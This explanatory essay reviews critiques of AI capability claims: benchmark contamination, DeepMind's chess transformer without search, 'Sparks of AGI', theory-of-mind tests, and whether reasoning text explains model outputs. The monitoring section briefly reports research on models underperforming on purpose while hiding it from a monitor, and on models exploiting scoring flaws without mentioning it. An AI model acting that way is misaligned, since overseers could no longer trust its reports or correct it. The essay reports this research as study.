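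Even if a test is encrypted, training data can contain duplicates of its questions that are worded differently but teach the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for such duplicates and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. With duplicates as rare as they estimated them to be in real training data, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

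The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one test instead of a general skill. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control benchmark for MuSR. It is also debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might teach, so encrypting the test file would not keep such material out of training data.

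Some benchmark builders now keep their questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions. OpenAI has experts write tasks privately for one of its benchmarks, and calls this expensive but increasingly necessary. However, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can leak into training, for example when one model learns from another's output. Private tests have therefore mostly supplemented the 2023 precautions rather than replaced them, and OpenAI still advises people who publish a test to protect it with a password.

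In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Nobody had solved the problem before, so a leaked answer cannot explain the result, and memory of old test questions does not account for everything these systems can do. How much credit the model deserves is a separate question. Williams credits the mathematician in the headline, while Euronews credits AI in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).

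### The chess network of 2024

In February 2024, Goldberg wrote about another result that leaked answers don't explain. Google DeepMind had just released *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Chess games soon reach positions that no one has recorded, so a program cannot play well from memory alone. The dispute was over what the program's good play implied.

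Strong chess programs normally search, which means that they work through many possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could do without this. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and produced 15.3 billion estimates. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict them. To play, the program picks the move

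$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where s is the current position, a is a legal move and Q̂ is the network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. It compares the available moves without playing out what might follow. In blitz (fast) games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which the paper called grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

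Goldberg (2024) first reacted to Google DeepMind's paper on a grandmaster-level chess AI with "wow, crazy and interesting". After a closer reading he still found it both, but less so. He was more critical of other readers, many of whom had drawn conclusions about the future learning abilities of AI, or about neural networks learning meaning from observation. He called these reactions "really over-the-top" and pointed out that the paper made no such claims. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind develops grandmaster-level chess AI with language model architecture*, for instance, presented the program as evidence that transformers can be more than "stochastic parrots".

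Goldberg was right that the network did not work out chess by watching people play, because an engine that searches had already scored every move the network learned from. But he was too lenient with the paper, which gave readers some encouragement to draw sweeping conclusions. In the conclusion of the first version, Ruoss and colleagues wrote that their work, with other studies, implied a "paradigm-shift" away from seeing large transformers as mere statistical pattern recognisers.

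Goldberg's essay also objected to how the researchers had set up the problem, according to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The network receives only the current board position, not the moves that led to it. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but a single position doesn't show whether it has occurred before. Goldberg went further and claimed that a network would find it very hard to learn this rule from observation at all. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and added a workaround. Before each move, their program checks whether the move would make a position occur for the third time and, if so, sets its chance of winning to 50%. The program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

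The program had a related weakness in positions it was clearly winning. The network sorts the chance of winning into 128 bands, and every forced checkmate falls into the top one, whether it takes three moves or five. Since the network has no record of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, when its five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the program checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rated it as winning, played Stockfish's move. So in some of the games the program won "without search", an engine that searches chose some of the moves, though only once the win was almost certain.

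The LessWrong post's author replied that such choices hardly matter for playing strength, since earlier moves rarely affect which move is best and a player could reach grandmaster level without knowing the repetition rule. That argument is convincing about strength, but the program still isn't proof that a network can pick up the rules of a game by itself, because the researchers had to add part of one rule by hand.

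The post's author questioned the rating, which rested on about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a program and who may not be typical players. One of the researchers replied in the comments that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. The 6–0 result is stronger evidence than the 365 games, whose opponents included beginners. If two players were evenly matched, a given one would win all six games less than 2% of the time, even if no game could end in a draw. But the researcher also mentioned other games against grandmasters without giving full results, so the 6–0 may have been the best of several matches. The post's author accepted the answer and added a correction at the top of the post.

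Goldberg had written that earlier programs at this level all used search. In the same discussion, a commenter questioned whether the result was new, noting that the team behind Leela Chess Zero, another engine, regularly claimed grandmaster strength for its networks without search. In the paper's published version, one of Leela's networks, playing without search, had a rating of 2318 against other programs, slightly above DeepMind's 2299.

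That version appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later in 2024. Its new title describes the method as "amortized planning", which means doing the heavy calculation during training so that the program needs little when it plays. "Grandmaster level" moved to a bracket in the abstract, along with an acknowledgment that the network does not fully match Stockfish. It is unknown whether the criticism influenced the change, but Goldberg had asked for a similar one in 2017, when the MILA paper kept its title.

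## Reading general intelligence and human thought into model output

AGI has no agreed measure, so any claim to have found it depends heavily on what the claimants count as evidence. In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and twelve colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They had given it tasks in mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, and judged its performance "strikingly close to human-level". Much of their evidence consisted of selected examples.

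They also gave caveats: they had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing, had looked specifically for its limitations, and thought that a fuller AGI might need something beyond next-word prediction. According to The Decoder, they called GPT-4 only a first step and took AGI to mean AI at the human level. That definition doesn't specify how far below the human level a system can be and still count as an early version.

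The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of such claims, objected to this vagueness the day after the paper came out. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator might also be an early, incomplete AGI. The paper's wording is hard to prove wrong, but the calculator comparison is unfair because a calculator does one kind of task, and Bubeck and colleagues based their case on breadth. AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) pointed to a possible bias, since Microsoft had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

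Goldberg co-wrote a study that disputes a claim in the Sparks paper that GPT-4 "has a very advanced level of theory of mind". Searches turn up no post by him about the paper itself.

### Clever Hans and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say that Sally will look in the basket understand that she can believe something they know is false.

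In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed, on the basis of 40 such stories, that this ability had emerged spontaneously in newer language models. Bubeck and colleagues relied on ten examples. A 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others had reached the opposite conclusion. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), by Shapira, Levy, Sap, Goldberg and four others, tried to resolve the disagreement with a larger set of tests. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from people nearby. Shapira and colleagues wanted to know whether language models were also using a shortcut to find the right answers.

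They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and AI21 on six tasks. As a baseline, they calculated the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Baseline | GPT-4 | Best of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings and motives of moving shapes | 52% | 94% | 96% |
| Motives and reactions in everyday situations | 36% | 79% | 86% |
| Where characters think an object is | 56% | 70% | 81% |
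| What follows from "knows" and "thinks" | 63% | 43% | 63% |
| False-belief stories and altered versions | 25% | 57% | 61% |
| Recognising a faux pas | 30% | 27% | 27% |

For the last two tasks, the table counts a story only if the model answered every question about it correctly. In a typical faux pas, a guest mentions liking every cake except apple pie, which the hosts have just baked. GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions about faux pas stories correctly, but rarely all four about the same story.

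GPT-4's 43% on "knows" and "thinks" is surprisingly low, because the task comes from BIG-Bench and OpenAI had acknowledged training GPT-4 on some BIG-Bench test data. Shapira and colleagues checked for contamination in the task about everyday situations by comparing scores on its public questions with scores on a secret set. They found no significant difference, but considered the result inconclusive because the models might have trained on similar questions.

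An example from the paper shows how a small change to a story can expose a shortcut. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room. Michal moves it to box B, and Natalie returns. ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A. In the altered version, Natalie stays in the room while Michal moves the ring, so she should look in box B. ChatGPT still chose box A, explaining that Natalie "did not witness Michal moving the ring". That explanation fits the original story, which closely follows the Sally–Anne test. The altered version doesn't specify whether Natalie was watching, but ChatGPT treated it as a fact that she wasn't.

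The researchers did the same more systematically with Kosinski's stories, using changes that the psychologist Tomer Ullman had proposed. In the stories where someone moves an object while the main character is away, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions about beliefs correctly in the original versions, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It answered none correctly when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on top of them instead of inside. There were only 73 stories of this type, including the originals, so each percentage is based on few stories, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from nearly all to none.

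An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored higher on these two changes, at 66.7% and 71.4%. The higher scores don't necessarily reflect better understanding, since a model that simply names the object's real location would also get these versions right.

Shapira and colleagues suggested two reasons newer models might fail. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their texts may favour a surprising continuation in which someone is mistaken. Training to follow instructions may also lead a model to treat every detail in the prompt as important, including a false label on a transparent container.

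They concluded that the models had an "enhanced yet limited" theory of mind, and the scores support this. The results contradict the claim that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind, but they don't show that GPT-4 had none. They also don't address what Bubeck and colleagues reported about mathematics or programming, so they weaken the case for "sparks" of AGI without refuting it.

It goes too far to say that a model that fails at least one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Read strictly, that rule would mean that many people lack it too. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), people answered correctly only 82.7% of the time on an ordinary false-belief task, compared with 73.4% for the best GPT-3 model.

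Their warning about selected examples is more convincing. Developers train chatbots to hedge, so a chatbot may offer several possible answers, each with a reason. A reader who already knows the right answer may notice it among them and conclude that the model got the question right. Shapira and colleagues connected this with the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people assume that a computer's behaviour has the same causes as a person's. They also warned against giving models psychological tests designed for people. A person who passes one test of theory of mind is likely to have the wider ability, but nobody has established that this is true of models.

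### Replies and newer models

Kosinski's 2024 version of the study addressed the worry that models had memorised the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. This is a human-level result in a sense, but GPT-4 failed many of the altered versions, which were also new.

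Another reply is that the altered stories test the wrong thing. Language models learn about the world through text and have never seen a transparent bag, so a failure may reflect poor knowledge of physical objects rather than of minds. Shapira and colleagues conceded that a blind baby would lack this knowledge too. The objection is reasonable for transparent containers, but it doesn't explain the mistake about Natalie. Avoiding that mistake required knowing only that people usually notice what happens in front of them.

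People might also make mistakes on altered stories, especially if they skim. Shapira and colleagues did not report human scores on these stories, so the failures show that the models relied on shortcuts, but not how much worse the models did than people would.

Altering the tests affects newer models much less. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write reasoning text before they answer. The models had nearly perfect scores on the standard tests. For the altered tests, the researchers wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's changes, with two questions per change. On five of the changes, Claude answered all ten questions correctly with its reasoning turned on and earned 7 points out of 10 with it turned off.

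Almost every model failed on the other two changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, even though the flower would be in plain sight on the suitcase when Adu came back. GPT-4 had failed a similar change in the earlier study. De Haan and colleagues suspected that people find such stories easy because they picture the scene. They attributed the newer models' gains to finding the right answer more reliably, and doubted that the models had acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

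A test can avoid famous stories by making the model act on its predictions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, did this with games and compared models with 251 people. In one game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would adapt. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, but when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, also about the human level. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that replaced the three moves with meaningless letters, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

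These results are hard to explain as memorization of the Sally–Anne test. They are weaker evidence that language models represent others' beliefs, because a player can do well by predicting an opponent's choices without representing what the opponent thinks. Sohail and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to the language models' choices, but a good fit is indirect evidence of how the language models made them.

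*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and others examined the internal activity of two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers could read off separately what a character believed and what was actually true. So at least some models represent the two separately, although this doesn't prove that they use the represented belief to answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* still describes leading models' theory of mind as brittle when a test's format changes. Shapira and colleagues concluded something similar about GPT-4, but models now fail in fewer cases, and their successes are harder to dismiss as shortcuts.

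### What people see in reasoning text

People might try to find out whether a model took a shortcut by reading the steps it wrote before answering. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones. Levy led the work, and Goldberg and Elyoseph advised on its design and analysis.

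They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school mathematics problems, and split each reasoning text into sentences. To find out whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target again. The target depended on the deleted sentence if its meaning changed:

$$f(q, T) \not\approx f(q, T \setminus \{c\})$$

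Here q is the problem, T is all the reasoning text before the target, c is the deleted sentence, and f gives the sentence the model writes next. The sign in the middle means the two results differ in meaning. The researchers removed randomness from the models' output, so only the deletion could cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two versions of the target were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They checked 200 of that model's judgements by hand and agreed with them all.

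Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four marked sentences, only one of which influenced the target. Participants also saw the beginning of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and no one scored above 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%. Accuracy was also 40% on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed (the abstract gives 42%). People with a technical background or more frequent AI use did no better.

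The average hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, below chance. This doesn't fit well with the paper's description of the failure as universal.

One of their examples shows why the task was hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model began to plan its calculation instead of stating the length of a sprint. A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that restates the numbers.

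The example also shows that deleting one sentence at a time misses any fact that appears twice. Without the sentence that contains the numbers, the model can still read them in the problem itself, so the target may not change even though the model needs the information. The method also counts a change in what comes next as a dependence, even if the model would have written the same thing one sentence later and reached the same answer. Participants who looked for the source of a fact were therefore answering a somewhat different question from the one the method tests.

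The experiment shows that people are poor at guessing which deletion will change a model's next sentence. The paper presents this ability as a necessary condition for using the text as an explanation. It is necessary if the explanation has to be accurate sentence by sentence, but not for weaker uses, such as checking a calculation. The experiment did not test how well people do on reasoning written by a person, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to AI.

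By the standard Goldberg applied in 2017, the title is too broad for a paper on two models and 15 easy problems, though the authors listed this narrow choice among the paper's limitations. On Bluesky in August 2025, Goldberg asked what would happen if people's narratives about such texts were wrong, and answered, "We measure that and find it usually is."

### Stored state, explanation and monitoring

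In December 2025, the same three researchers and Shauli Ravfogel followed this up with *State over Tokens*, which tried to describe what reasoning text is, if it isn't an explanation. Levy and colleagues compared the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The board has to hold whatever that person needs next, but it need not show every calculation, and a stranger may misread it.

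Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number can be calculated from the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the earlier numbers to get to 42, but the formula can't be read off from them. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, so it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well, but someone who assumed it was calculating with the numbers as written would be wrong.

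This proves that useful intermediate text can be incomplete or have a hidden meaning, but not that language models write in such a code. The authors mention a reason to doubt that they do. After training on so much ordinary language, models may tend to use words in their ordinary sense, because an elaborate code would take extra computation. Elsewhere, the authors claimed more than their evidence supports. They reviewed evidence that reasoning text is not reliably faithful, meaning that it doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, but then listed as a fact that it is not a faithful explanation.

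The difference matters for monitoring, in which people or programs read reasoning text for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. A monitor needs to know only whether the text reveals a dangerous plan, not which sentence caused which. *State over Tokens* cites a 2025 paper in which Emmons and others found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the reasoning text to do the task. The whiteboard comparison helps explain this, since a plan too long for one step has to be stored somewhere. The paper also cites work by Li and others showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests while hiding this from a monitor. De Haan and colleagues summarise earlier research in which models seldom mentioned exploiting a flaw in their scoring when they could exploit it without writing anything down.

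Reasoning text can therefore be useful evidence without being a full account. In its reasoning summary for the flower story, Claude described the problem as a classic false-belief task and then reached the wrong answer. That sentence is a good clue to the mistake, but to know whether it mattered, one would have to remove it and see whether the answer changed. Levy and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers investigate such texts instead of taking them at face value.

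### Whether models "learn" from examples

Goldberg also objects to some common terms in his field. "In-context learning" usually refers to a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. On 16 November 2025, Goldberg wrote on Bluesky that this is "clearly NOT" learning, because it is ephemeral. He called it a form of generalisation from examples, which he found "very cool", and asked what to call it instead. The ability itself had already impressed him in GPT-3.

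His reason is sound for the model itself, which retains nothing from the examples once they are gone. The reason is less clearly sound for agents, because a program can save the examples and put them back into the input every time. The system as a whole then keeps the skill, although the model hasn't changed.

Papers that Goldberg co-wrote also use human terms. Shapira and colleagues used "neural theory of mind" throughout, but asked readers not to take it as a claim about how AI thinks. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg called reasoning models "a new kind of language-users" while warning people not to read such models' text as they would a person's.
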